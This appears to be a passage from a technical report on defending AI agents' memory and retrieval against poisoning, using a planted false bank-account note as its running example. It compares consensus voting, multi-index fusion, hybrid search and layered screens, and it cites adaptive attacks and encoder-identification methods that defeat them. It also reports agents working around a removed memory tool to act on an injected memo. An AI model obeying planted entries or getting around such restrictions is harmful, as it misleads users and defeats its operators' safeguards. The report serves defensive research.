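SMSR instead has a language model label each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and counts the labels. The three honest answers above all count as "neither" and win. In one run of the 15 questions, counting strings let 14 attacks succeed (an ASR of 93.3%), while counting labels on the same answers let 2 succeed (13.3%). Over 30 repetitions, the rate with labels was 37.8%. The single run therefore probably exaggerates the benefit, though Sharma did not repeat the string count.

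Sharma also reports an attack success rate of 3.8% for a baseline called A-MemGuard. This baseline generates one answer with memory and one without, and keeps the one without if they differ. It lacks the parallel reasoning paths of Wei and colleagues' system, so the result is weak evidence of how well that system works.

Each test question came with a correct answer and a malicious one, but a judge in a working agent would have no such answer key, so it could not tell whether 4417 or 9020 was right. It could still group answers that give the same number, which would be enough to stop differences in wording from splitting the honest vote.

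Random sampling also treats a lone true entry like a lone false one. If the March note is the only one of 20 candidates that gives 4417, each sample has a 25% chance of including it, and at least three of the five samples include it only 10.4% of the time. The agent would usually conclude that it doesn't know Alder's account. Sharma measured a much smaller loss on ordinary questions, from 90% correct to 85%, but with a memory of only ten entries, so each sample of five contained half of them.

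## Does agreement between several indices keep planted entries out?

A vote on answers needs a language model to read every entry, whereas cross-index consensus works earlier, during the search. The agent runs June's question through several separately built indices and favours entries that more than one index returns, or admits only those. This helps only if a planted entry that ranks high in one index tends to rank lower in the others.

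Developers use the term "multi-index" for three designs, which differ in what they can stop:

| Design | Attack it can stop | Attack it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Several encoders over the same entries | Text tuned to one encoder | Text whose ordinary meaning matches the question |
| Keyword and vector search over the same entries | Text that is close to the question as a vector but shares few of its words | Text that matches the question in both words and meaning |
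| Separate stores with separate writers | Entries planted in a minority of the stores | A falsehood that reaches most of the stores |

If all the indices cover the same memory, a planted entry, such as a false note about account 9020, is in every one of them. Some indices can lack the entry only if they cover separate stores.

### Four ways to combine the results

Suppose three indices each return a ranked list. Intersection admits only the entries on all three lists, and a two-of-three quorum admits those on at least two. Maximum score ranks each entry by the highest score any index gave it, so one index is enough to put an entry on top. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), a common method in hybrid search, ignores the scores and adds up points for rank:

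score(e) = sum over all indices i of 1 / (60 + rᵢ(e))

Here rᵢ(e) is the rank of entry e in index i, counted from zero. An index that doesn't return e adds nothing. The constant 60 keeps the differences between ranks small, so first place adds 1/60 = 0.0167 to the score and tenth place adds 1/69 = 0.0145.

A planted note that comes first in one index and is missing from the other two scores 1/60. If the true note has rank r in both of the other indices, it scores 2/(60 + r), which is higher as long as r is below 60. Even in sixtieth place on both lists (r = 59), the true note wins by 0.0168 to 0.0167. But if the planted note comes first in all three indices, it gets the highest possible score, 3/60 = 0.0500, and beats a true note in second place on every list, which scores 3/61 = 0.0492.

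RRF only reorders entries, so a planted note with 0.0167 points still reaches the top five if fewer than five entries score higher. This can happen when the lists share few entries. A quorum would exclude the note. Ranking by maximum score can also favour whichever index produces the largest numbers, because similarity scores from different encoders cover different ranges and BM25 scores have no upper limit.

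How much a quorum helps depends on how often the same attack works against several indices. Suppose a planted entry gets onto each list in 20% of attacks. If the indices fail independently, it gets onto exactly two lists in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of attacks and onto all three in 0.8%, so it passes a two-of-three quorum in 10.4%. If the same attacks succeed against every index, it passes in 20%, the same rate as with a single index. The right-hand column applies the same calculation to a true entry that each index finds 80% of the time.

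| Entry must be on | Planted entry admitted, independent failures | Planted entry admitted, identical failures | True entry admitted, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one list | 48.8% | 20% | 99.2% |
| At least two lists | 10.4% | 20% | 89.6% |
| All three lists | 0.8% | 20% | 51.2% |

Intersection is the strictest rule against planted entries, but here it would also lose nearly half of the true ones. The two-of-three quorum is a better compromise as long as each index is fairly reliable. If a planted entry gets onto each list independently with probability p, it passes the quorum with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is lower than p only when p is below one half. At p = 0.9, the quorum admits it 97.2% of the time.

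### One malicious store among three

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposed a common format for agents' memory operations and tested what happens when an attacker controls one of three stores. The memory held 50 synthetic entries, and each of 20 queries had two right answers among them. The two honest stores always ranked the right answers first and filled the rest of their lists at random. The malicious store put up to 50 planted entries at the top of its list.

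With RRF, recall@5 (here the share of right answers in the combined top five) stayed at 1.0, and no planted entry reached the top five, however many the attacker supplied. With maximum score, recall fell to 0.5 once the attacker had five entries, and planted entries took four of the five places. A malicious store can report any score, and maximum score uses the highest one. Adding the scores with equal weights did as well as RRF in this test, but it would presumably fail if the malicious store reported scores far above the normal range.

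The honest stores in this test were designed to always agree on the right answers. Munirathinam states this assumption and adds that the argument fails once there are as many malicious stores as honest ones. The router, which sends each query to all the stores, continues when one does not respond. If an honest store drops out, one honest and one malicious store remain, and their top entries tie at 1/60.

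The small memory probably also helped keep planted entries out. The router requests 20 entries from each store to fill five places, and two random lists of 20 from a memory of 50 share several entries by chance. Any entry on both honest lists outscores a planted one. In a large memory, the two honest lists might share only the two right answers. The best planted entries would then score 1/60 and 1/61 and take at least two of the three remaining places. Recall would still be 1.0, but the language model would receive the planted text along with the right answers.

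Most attacks on an agent's memory don't require control of a store, because the agent saves the planted note itself, for example after reading a false email. By default, memorywire's router writes each new entry to every store, so the note about account 9020 would be in all three and could get the full score of 3/60.

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 configurations on questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO, varying the retriever, the language model and the number of passages retrieved (k). Some configurations had a single poisoned database, while others had two copies of the same database, with passages planted in one or both. The researchers estimated that adding a second copy lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 4.4 percentage points, while poisoning that copy as well raised it by 6.2. On these estimates, attacks succeed slightly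 more often against two poisoned copies than against a single poisoned database.

The clean copy did little to keep planted passages out of the results, where they appeared at a high rate in every arrangement. The system apparently pooled results from both copies without requiring agreement, so the benefit came from the extra true passages the model could read. BM25 was the most exposed of the three retrievers. Each planted passage opened with the question itself, which suits a keyword search like BM25. Compared with BM25, a vector retriever lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an estimated 7.3 points, and a graph-based one, which follows links between documents, lowered it by 14.3.

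### Keyword search alongside vector search

Hybrid search needs no second store, and many systems already use it because it improves ordinary results. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested it as a defence, using a weighted sum instead of RRF:

score = α × (vector score) + (1 − α) × (BM25 score)

The system first rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query. Suppose α, the weight on the vector score, is 0.7, and an attacker has tuned a passage to the encoder without using the question's words. That passage might have a vector score of 1.0 and a keyword score of 0, for a total of 0.70. A true passage with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.74 and ranks above it. The false note about Alder uses the question's own words, so it could score close to 1.0 on both.

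Thornton's attack uses two planted documents, one that looks harmless and one that carries the malicious instructions, and both must reach the top five results. On 67,941 posts from a security forum, vector search returned both documents in 38% of 50 attacks. Hybrid search never returned both, with α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The attack also failed in 25 configurations where the attacker added keywords to the documents.

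Attackers who tuned their text to both signals at once did far better. Hybrid search returned both of their documents in all 25 attempts at every weight. Thornton reports a lower success rate, 20–44%, because it also requires the documents to stay hidden, appearing for fewer than 30% of harmless queries. By that measure, the original attack on plain vector search succeeded only 6% of the time. The joint attack on hybrid search therefore succeeded more often than the simpler attack on an undefended system, but it was tested on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where it faced less competition.

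The fall from 38% to zero also did not carry over to a second collection. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the search returned both planted documents in all 25 trials, with or without the keyword component, even though the attacker had tuned them only to the encoder. Thornton counts these trials as failed attacks because the documents also appeared for harmless queries, but that might not matter to an attacker who needs only one fraudulent payment.

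Thornton recommends giving the keyword score at least half the weight. However, raising that weight by lowering α from 0.7 to 0.3 increased the success rate of joint attacks from 20% to 44%. The best weight depends on which attack the operator expects.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tried a much simpler attack, planting documents that contain the question followed by unrelated instructions. Their hybrid search used RRF with the constant 60 to combine BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives vectors from words that tend to occur together. They tested it on SciFact, a collection for checking scientific claims, and on NFCorpus. The table gives the share of queries for which at least one of five planted documents reached the top ten.

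| Search method | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| Latent semantic analysis | 100% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid of the two | 100% | 91.0% |
| BGE-small, a modern encoder | 100% | 98.8% |

On NFCorpus, the hybrid returned planted documents for more queries than either of its parts did alone. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) scores entries higher when they appear on both lists, as the planted documents did here. One planted document per query was almost as effective as five, reaching the top ten for 100% of SciFact queries and 88.9% of NFCorpus queries.

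The attacker did not need the whole question either. For SciFact queries with at least eight significant words, planted documents containing two of those words, chosen at random, reached the hybrid's top ten 39.5% of the time, and documents containing four did so 89.5% of the time. An attacker who guesses that someone will ask about Alder's account already has most of the important words.

These rates measure only retrieval, since no language model answered the queries. Both collections are small, with about 5,200 and 3,600 documents. Adding latent semantic analysis to BM25 also lowered search quality on unpoisoned SciFact from 0.66 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1. A modern encoder would work better with BM25, but BGE-small's results give no reason to expect it to keep these documents out.

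Keyword search can help more as a filter that every entry must pass. When Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard, they first placed the planted passages directly among the 50 candidates that the Contriever encoder ranked. In a second experiment, they added the passages to the full collection, so each had to reach the top 50 in a BM25 keyword search before Contriever ranked it, which works like an intersection of the two methods.

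| Natural Questions, no other defence | Placed among the candidates | Had to pass BM25 first |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a planted passage in the top five | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| Queries with three planted passages in the top five | 52.9% | 19.9% |
| ASR when at least one reached the top five | 57.6% | 51.3% |

The attack succeeded on about 39% of all targeted queries (the first row multiplied by the last), down from 54%. The gate often removed enough planted passages that they were no longer the majority, but the one or two that remained were usually enough for the attack to succeed. The planted passages read like encyclopedia entries. Passages that repeat the question, as in PoisonedRAG, would probably pass the gate more often.

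Attackers can also prepare for retrievers they know nothing about. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write planted texts, rewarding it for texts that shared words with the question and were close to it under three different encoders. They planted one text per question, averaging about 31 words. All the retrievers they tried, including an encoder not used in training, BM25 and an open-source hybrid search engine, retrieved these texts almost every time. The training had partly covered BM25, since the reward for shared words came from part of its formula.

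Training against three encoders also produced higher success rates against retrievers not used in training than training against any one of them. In the main test, which used one of the three training encoders, a system running Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer to 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books. Rewording the questions lowered the attack success rate by only about 7%. An additional index would probably retrieve this attacker's text too.

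### Do different encoders fail together?

In the tests described earlier, strings of tokens tuned to one encoder rarely worked on another, so a quorum that requires each text to rank high in two of three encoders' indices should stop almost all such attacks. An attacker who knew all three encoders could plant a separate text for each, but each text would rank high in only one index and fail the quorum.

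Encoders also disagree about ordinary documents. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which encoders with similar vector spaces still returned largely different top-ten lists. This disagreement makes it harder for tuned text to pass a quorum, but also for a true entry that only one encoder ranks highly.

Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, offer some evidence about why certain texts work across encoders. They added strings of tokens to queries to make a search return passages on an unrelated topic. With the encoder they had tuned the string for, an average of 90.4 of the top 100 passages were on that topic. With other encoders, the average was 3.8.

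Garra and colleagues produced this gap by banning certain words. Without the ban, tuning tended to produce strings containing words from the target passages or words with related meanings, and these strings often worked on many encoders. Encoders seem to represent ordinary words in largely similar ways but differ on odd strings. A planted entry in plain language benefits from that similarity without any tuning.

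Encoders can also share a geometric weakness. If stored vectors vary independently around a centre with total variance m, their average squared distance is about m from the centre and 2m from one another. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most squared distances are close to these averages, so a vector placed at the centre is nearer to most stored vectors than they are to one another. Almost no real text has a vector near the centre.

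Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, divided a store into clusters and inserted vectors near each cluster's centre, equal in number to 1% of the store. On HotpotQA, a planted vector reached the top ten for 93% of queries with the Contriever encoder, 94% with BGE and 90% with GTE. On MS MARCO, the rates were 72%, 46% and 48%. They also compared exact search with three faster index types over the same vectors, and the rates differed by less than five points for any given encoder and dataset. Using several index types on one encoder's vectors therefore adds no useful diversity.

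This attacker has to insert vectors directly, for example by publishing a dataset with ready-made vectors. An agent that computes its own vectors from text is not vulnerable to this form of the attack. The encoders share the weakness, but each has its own centres, so the attacker would need a suitable vector for every index.

### Can an attacker identify the encoders?

Keeping an encoder's identity secret might stop attackers from tuning text to it. Garra and colleagues tested this with 53 encoders. The attacker could study 19 in advance and had to recognise the other 34 as unknown. One test used OpenWebUI, a popular system for chatting with documents, which rewrote the attacker's queries and reordered the results.

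| What the attacker sees | Queries sent | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked search results | 20 | 100% |
| The top three results, in no order | 400 | 94.3% |
| Only the language model's answers | 190 | 92.5% |
| Only the answers from OpenWebUI | 190 | 83.0% |

Some of the errors confused closely related encoders, such as two versions of the same one. Raelijohn and colleagues also identified encoders from unordered results, and some of their queries still worked when a second model reordered the results. They assumed that the attacker's list of candidates includes the right encoder and that the system searches public documents.

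Both methods require the attacker to send queries and see the results, so a stranger who can only email the company could not use them. An attacker with a user account could use them to identify the encoder and then tune text to it. An encoder the company trained itself would not be on a list of public models. Garra and colleagues leave hybrid search to future work, and a combined list of results might hide which encoder contributed each one. Until someone tests that, a company that uses public encoders should assume the attacker can identify them.

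### A falsehood in every index

Requiring agreement between indices that use different encoders and search methods should stop most text tuned to a single encoder, even if the attacker knows which encoders the agent uses. It does little against a false entry that is relevant to the question. The note about account 9020 matches June's question in both words and meaning, so every index is likely to return it. Their agreement confirms that the note is about Alder's account, but not that the number is right.

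Consensus can even favour the planted note over the true one. The true note from March shares few words with the question, so perhaps only one of the three indices returns it. A quorum would then admit the planted note and exclude the true one. RRF would score the planted note at up to 0.0500 and the true note at no more than 0.0167.

Indices offer better protection when they have separate writers. Suppose the finance department keeps a register of suppliers' accounts that only its staff can edit. The false email can get a note into the agent's memory but cannot change the register. The register's record and the March note both give 4417, but RRF would not count this as agreement, because it adds points together only when several indices return the same entry. The agent has to compare the account numbers in the entries.

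With only two stores, a conflict leaves no majority, so the company has to decide in advance which store to trust or when the agent should ask a person. The register must also stay independent, because if a clerk updates it from the agent's notes, both stores will soon give 9020.

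## How much protection do stacked layers add?

A company could put the false note about account 9020 through all four defences in turn, so that the note would affect a payment only if it passed every one. The share of planted entries that get this far is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄,

where p₁ is the share that passes the first layer, and each later p is the share of the remaining entries that passes the next one. Most published tests measure a layer on its own. Such a test doesn't show how the layer would do against entries that have already passed another.

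Suppose each of four layers misses 30% of attacks when tested alone. If the layers fail independently, about 0.8% of attacks get through all four (0.3⁴). If attacks that pass the first layer then have a 90% chance of passing each later one, about 22% get through (0.3 × 0.9³).

| Chance of passing each later layer, after passing the first | Attacks that pass all four |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent failures) | 0.8% |
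| 50% | 3.8% |
| 70% | 10.3% |
| 90% | 21.9% |
| 100% | 30% |

The result in the bottom row could easily occur in practice. If 70% of attacks are crude texts that every layer catches, and the other 30% are plain falsehoods that no layer recognises, each layer misses 30% and so do all four together. Attackers also make this result more likely, because they stop using texts that fail.

Even a low rate of attack success that remains after defences are in place matters when an agent runs every day. Gowda reports that the MINJA attack, whose entries reached the top results for only 14% of queries, achieves 90% compromise within four sessions. If queries are independent, about 15 give a 90% chance that a MINJA entry reaches the top results at least once (1 − 0.86¹⁵ ≈ 0.90). Gowda concludes that agents need several defences in combination.

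### Layers whose gains add up

The attack in *SilentRetrieval* plants one fluent passage per question, tuned to the Contriever encoder. On a version of Natural Questions with 361,000 passages, and with Llama 2 7B answering, it succeeded 57.5% of the time. *SilentRetrieval* also tests hybrid search, passage isolation (a vote among separate answers, as in RobustRAG) and a reranker as defences. A reranker is a second model that scores how well each shortlisted passage matches the question. It is slower than comparing vectors but more precise, because it processes the question and passage together, while an encoder processes them separately.

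The right-hand column below shows the ASR that independent failures would give, calculated from the results for single defences.

| Defence | Measured ASR | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | |
| Hybrid search | 52.3% | |
| Reranker | 46.8% | |
| Passage isolation, five passages | 38.2% | |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 41.5% | 42.6% |
| All three | 25.6% | 28.3% |

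Hybrid search lowers the ASR by 5.2 points, the reranker by 10.7 and the two together by 16.0, almost exactly the sum. All three layers together do slightly better than they would if they worked independently, probably because they use different evidence: shared words, a close reading of one passage, and the answers in the other passages.

An attacker who took the keyword search and the reranker into account raised the attack success rate against those two layers from 41.5% to 44.1%. The same approach gained more against the reranker alone, from 46.8% to 51.2%, so satisfying several checks at once was harder than satisfying one. However, this attacker used the same family of reranker as the defender, and the paper has no adaptive test against passage isolation.

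The combined protection is still modest, since a quarter of the attacks succeed against all three layers. Raising the number of isolated passages from five to ten only lowers the attack success rate to 21.3%. These attacks planted one passage per question, so the attacker never had a majority in the vote. Planting three per question raised the success rate without any defence to 69.2%, and would probably weaken passage isolation more than it would weaken the other two layers.

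### Three layers that an adaptive attacker defeated

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much worse outcome in *TriShieldRAG*. Their system screens each passage before storage, ranks the retrieved passages by trust, and has three language models vote on the answer. They tested it with PoisonedRAG's planted texts, five for each of 100 questions, in the same Natural Questions database. The retriever returned five passages per question. They then repeated the test with an adaptive attacker.

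| Dataset | Original attack: no defence / TriShieldRAG | Adaptive attack: no defence / TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79% / 1% | 56% / 62% |
| HotpotQA | 89% / 10% | 86% / 85% |

The write-time screen provided almost all the protection against the original attack on Natural Questions, blocking planted texts for 99 of the 100 questions. It relied on a single feature of how the texts were put together, which gave every planted text a score of exactly 0.5, the lowest score that leads to rejection. When the adaptive attacker changed only the formatting and kept the false passages word for word, all 500 texts passed the screen. This attacker needed no access to the retriever. Another of the screen's detectors, meant to flag texts unlike the rest of the database, was inactive because the code never fitted it to the data.

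The 1% result therefore doesn't measure how well the two later layers work, because they had almost no planted text to deal with. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had the same problem in their GPT-4o-mini test, where the memory was empty and a second filter, applied at retrieval, had nothing to check.

### Why the trust ranking and the vote failed together

TriShieldRAG's second layer gives each retrieved passage a trust score:

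trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Consistency is the share of a passage's words that also occur in the other retrieved passages. Suppose June's search returns three planted notes about account 9020 and the true note from March. The system doesn't know any of their sources, so each note gets a source score of 0.5. The planted notes repeat one another, so say their consistency is 0.9 and the true note's is 0.5. Relevance is 0.95 for each planted note and 0.89 for the true one. Adding the weighted scores for source, consistency and relevance gives each planted note 0.225 + 0.315 + 0.190 = 0.73 and the true note 0.225 + 0.175 + 0.178 = 0.58, so the true note ranks last.

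Mohanty and colleagues had expected planted passages to become more consistent than the others only when they made up half of the retrieved set. This happened at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. One planted passage among five is 20%, close to the Natural Questions threshold. The defence also had unrealistic help in these tests, because the planted passages were labelled as poisoned, which lowered their source score to 0.1.

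The third layer sends the same question to Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 and accepts an answer that at least two of them give. Mohanty and colleagues chose models from three companies so that a text that misled one might not mislead the others. But all three models read the same five passages. In a separate experiment, the researchers fixed the number of planted passages and measured how much the models agreed.

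| Planted passages among five | ASR | Average agreement (1 = unanimous) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The three models agreed most often when all five passages were false, and 99% of the answers were then the attacker's. Although the models were trained on different data, the passages gave them only one answer. The vote measures whether the passages are consistent with one another, which they are when all of them are poisoned. Passage isolation, which gives each passage one vote, avoids part of this problem.

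When the models disagree, TriShieldRAG discards the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and repeats the vote. In the Alder example, that would discard the true note. Mohanty and colleagues say this is why the defended system did worse than the undefended one on Natural Questions (62% against 56%), but their own figures give little support for that explanation. In the experiment with fixed numbers of planted passages, the retry discarded a true passage for 11 of 100 questions when there was no attack, for one question with two planted passages, and for none with three or more. Another possible cause is the panel, in which the two smaller models sometimes outvoted Claude when it had the right answer. The undefended system used a single model.

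The claim that TriShieldRAG does more harm than good also depends on which attacks are compared. An attacker who faces no defence would use the original texts, which succeed 79% of the time on Natural Questions. Against TriShieldRAG, the attacker would do better with the reformatted version, which succeeds 62% of the time. If the attacker uses the best option in each case, the three layers lower the ASR by 17 points on Natural Questions and by 4 on HotpotQA (from 89% to 85%). That is some protection, but far less than the reductions of 78 and 79 points in the non-adaptive test.

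### Filters that never catch the attack

A layer adds no protection if it checks the wrong text or can't recognise the attack. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) compares six defences on an agent that handles email. A document in the company's files, written like a compliance memo, contains an instruction to copy outgoing email to an outside address. The agent saves this rule in its memory, completes two harmless sessions, and then drafts a status email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends a copy to the attacker.

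Leong ran nine open-weight models under attack, 40 times with each defence and 40 times with none, then repeated everything without an attack, for 5,040 runs in all. The results for two models did not recur in later tests, so the right-hand column excludes those models.

| Defence | ASR, nine models | ASR, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Two filters on the user's request | 88.9% each | 100% each |
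| Two filters on retrieved documents | 88.9% each | 100% each |
| Security rules in the agent's instructions | 77.8% | 100% |
| No tool for reading stored entries | 11.1% | 0% |

The filters on the user's request could not catch the malicious text, because it arrived in a document. The filters on retrieved documents did process the text, but one was a classifier built from 60 examples and the other was a small language model, and neither recognised it as malicious.

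Leong tested each defence only on its own. According to the records, however, none of the four filters changed, removed or flagged anything during the sessions in which the agent read the malicious document, so it is fairly safe to infer that all four together would have stopped nothing. In the formula above, p is 100% for every filter.

A better detector in the same position might change this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the malicious memo all 50 times it was presented and flagged none of the harmless documents. However, the test used only one memo and ten harmless documents, and Leong did not run these models as a defence inside the agent.

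Removing the tool that reads stored entries worked without needing to detect the attack, because the agent could no longer look up the rule. It also removes much of the benefit of having a memory. Some models got around the restriction by finding the original memo again in the company's files. In further tests, three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI did this and sent the email in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

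Blocking both routes closed the gap. Without the memory tool, GPT-5.1 still carried out the attack in 74.7% of runs, every time after searching the files. When Leong also removed the file search, it succeeded in none of 285 runs. Here the second restriction helped because it covered a route that the first left open. (Leong collected these runs before correcting a fault in the memory tool, so the exact rates are less certain than the explanation.)

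The signatures and random sampling in Sharma's system also cover different routes into memory. An average pass rate for either layer would hide this, because it would depend on the mix of attacks in the test.

### Screening an entry twice

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested a combination closer to the defences in this report. Their system, AM-Sentry, uses a language model to judge each entry before storage and again at retrieval. The attacks arrived as emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, about 98% of the planted texts entered the agents' memories, and the average activation rate, or how often a planted entry changed the agent's behaviour, was about 60%.

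AM-Sentry has three write-time policies. The loosest asks only whether an entry will be useful. The middle one has the model score the entry and then computes two numbers:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The policy stores an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted sender has a type score of 1.0 and an origin score of 0.2, so its vulnerability is 0.8 and the policy rejects it. But the policy stores the false note about Alder. The note is contact information, which has a type score of 0.1, and it comes from a client's email, which has an origin score of 0.5, so its vulnerability is 0.05. With a utility of 1.0 and medium trust (0.5), its usefulness is 0.8. Torres and colleagues say they chose the weights by intuition.

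Under the strictest policy, a judge applies a seven-point checklist and rejects any entry that seems able to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. A second judge then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. At retrieval, a separate screen removes entries that are irrelevant to the request, give instructions from an untrusted source, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims.

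Torres and colleagues ran five memory systems with four language models. The table shows average results for the strictest policy.

| Language model | Planted entries stored, policy alone | ASR, policy and retrieval screen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | below 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 20% |

The two columns measure different things, and many stored entries never change what the agent does, so the difference between the columns is not the effect of the screen. If 60% of the stored entries had taken effect, as in the undefended test, the policy alone would have given the first three models an ASR of about 9%. That is below 12%, so these figures aren't evidence that the screen helped them. For Llama, the same calculation gives 46%, well above the measured 20%, which suggests that the screen caught many entries that the policy had missed. The screen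 also made up for much of the permissiveness of the two looser policies.

Torres and colleagues did not test the retrieval screen alone, so their results don't show how much each layer contributes. They also did not test AM-Sentry against an attacker who knew about it. Both layers use a language model to judge whether a text looks safe, so a text worded to pass the first check might well pass the second.

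Combined defences also gave only partial protection in an earlier benchmark. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences. Methods that tried to detect planted texts made almost no difference to most attacks. Changes to prompts and retrieval helped against attacks that make a system refuse to answer, but not much against those that plant a specific falsehood. Defences that combined detection with changes to the prompt or the system did consistently better than the rest.

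One of the largest reductions in attack success rate in that benchmark came when Zhang and colleagues expanded each database with more texts that gave the correct answer. On Natural Questions, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%. It was less effective against an attack that needs only one planted text per question, whose success rate fell from 88% to 50%.

### No test of all four layers together

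No published study appears to test a hardened retriever, write-time screening, query-time verification and cross-index consensus together. TriShieldRAG comes close with three layers, but Mohanty and colleagues deliberately kept an ordinary encoder so that a hardened one would not affect the results. The tests in *SilentRetrieval* have no write-time screen. RAGuard pairs a trained retriever with a query-time check, and nearly all of its measured protection comes from the check. To find out what each layer adds, researchers would have to test all 16 combinations of the four defences against attackers who know which are switched on.

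Multiplying results from separate papers can't replace testing the layers together. RAGPart's 6% on Natural Questions is the share of queries that retrieve a malicious document, while CoordGuard's 17% is the share of attacks that succeed after a planted passage has reached the top five. Even if the two rates measured the same thing, multiplying them would assume that CoordGuard works as well against the passages that get past RAGPart as against those in its own test.

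The four layers may not fail independently. A hardened retriever and an agreement rule across several encoders both work best against text tuned to one encoder. Both are likely to admit a plainly worded false note about Alder, so adding the second to the first may do little against that note. Trust scores based on consistency and votes among passages both fail when planted entries dominate the results. Comparing the account number with the finance department's own register could still catch the note after the other layers had let it through, because the attacker's email cannot change the register.

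## How much time and storage does each layer need?

Defences require time and storage at three points. Some work is needed only before the agent starts or after a major change: training an encoder, encoding the whole store, building an index and setting thresholds. Other work is needed each time the agent saves an entry and each time it searches its memory.

How often a check runs can matter more than how fast it is. Suppose the company's agent saves 200 entries and handles 2,000 requests a day, and one answer from the language model takes two seconds. Gowda measured the times per entry below, and the last row is simple arithmetic.

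| Check | Runs on | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD's comparison with recent queries (0.8 ms) | each new entry | 0.16 seconds |
| Language model as judge (1.2 s) | each new entry | 4 minutes |
| Language model rewriting the entry (about 3 s) | each new entry | 10 minutes |
| Five extra model calls (2 s each) | each request | 5.6 hours |

Gowda makes the same point about A-MemGuard, the consensus check on lines of reasoning. It adds computation to every query, and more as k grows, while a write-time screen runs only once per entry. The write-time screen's advantage shrinks if the agent saves a record of every request. With 2,000 new entries a day, the model judge would take 40 minutes to screen them.

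### Checks before storage

Write-time checks that use rules or vector comparisons take a few milliseconds at most, while those that call a language model take seconds.

| Check | Time per entry | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.1 ms | Apple M-series computer, 16 GB of memory, 200 stored entries | Gowda |
| MEMSAD | 0.8 ms | Same computer, 20 recent queries, vectors of 384 components | Gowda |
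| MEMSAD and two other screens | 2.1 ms | Same | Gowda |
| SENTINEL | Under 1 ms | Hardware not stated | Karamchandani and colleagues |
| Check for coordinated groups | 0.29 ms | Index of 100,000 documents, hardware not stated | Pathak and Sharma |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 1.2 s | Remote model | Gowda |
| Mem0's rewriting | About 3 s | Store of 1,000 entries | Gowda |

The fast checks take little time compared with the rest of saving an entry. Pathak and Sharma measured 2.97 ms to insert a document into the index, so their group check adds about 10%. That check doesn't slow down as the store grows, because it compares new entries with a fixed set of test queries. MEMSAD's running time grows with the number of recent queries it keeps. With 2,000 queries instead of 20, it would make 100 times as many comparisons, although an approximate search of the query list cuts the time, from 0.8 ms to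 0.3 ms in the small test.

A complete write also includes encoding the text and saving the record. In tests of memorywire, the common format for agents' memory operations, Munirathinam measured a median of 37.8 ms per write on a set of 100 facts. The studies used different test setups, so the comparison is rough, but a 2 ms screen would add about 5% to such a write, while a model judge would make the write more than 30 times as long.

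Gowda suggests running MEMSAD on every entry and sending only borderline cases to the language model. If 5% of entries are borderline, the average time per entry is 0.8 + 0.05 × 1,200 = 61 ms, about a twentieth of the time the language model would take to judge every entry. This is less secure than judging every entry, because if nobody has asked about Alder's account lately, MEMSAD gives the false note a low score and the language model never checks it.

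Group checks also cause a delay beyond their running time, because they need several entries to compare before they can find coordinated ones. Pathak and Sharma describe two ways to provide these entries. The agent can hold new entries back for a short time, which delays every write, or it can store them at once and check them afterwards, which leaves a period when planted entries are in use. If the agent runs the group check every hour, an employee who pays Alder before the next check may still pay the wrong account.

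Human approval takes the longest. Memorywire hides an entry awaiting approval from searches until a reviewer accepts it, which protects the agent from the entry but also prevents the agent from using it. If the reviewer checks the queue once a day, Alder's genuine change of bank could take a day to reach the agent.

### The time for one query

If an agent searches several indices at once, it waits for the slowest of them:

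query time = encoding + slowest search + fusion + verification

Suppose, as an invented example, that encoding the question takes 10 ms, the three searches take 8, 12 and 20 ms, and combining the lists takes 1 ms. If the searches run in parallel, the agent has its results after 10 + 20 + 1 = 31 ms, which is close to the median of 40.6 ms that Munirathinam measured for memorywire queries. Running the searches one after another would raise the total to 51 ms. Adding a 120 ms reranker to the parallel version would raise it to 151 ms, so verification would take most of the time even without a call to a language model.

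If each index has its own encoder, the agent has to encode the question three times. It can do so in parallel, and the first two terms of the formula are then replaced by the combined encoding and search time of the slowest index. A large encoder that resists attacks well may therefore determine how long all three take.

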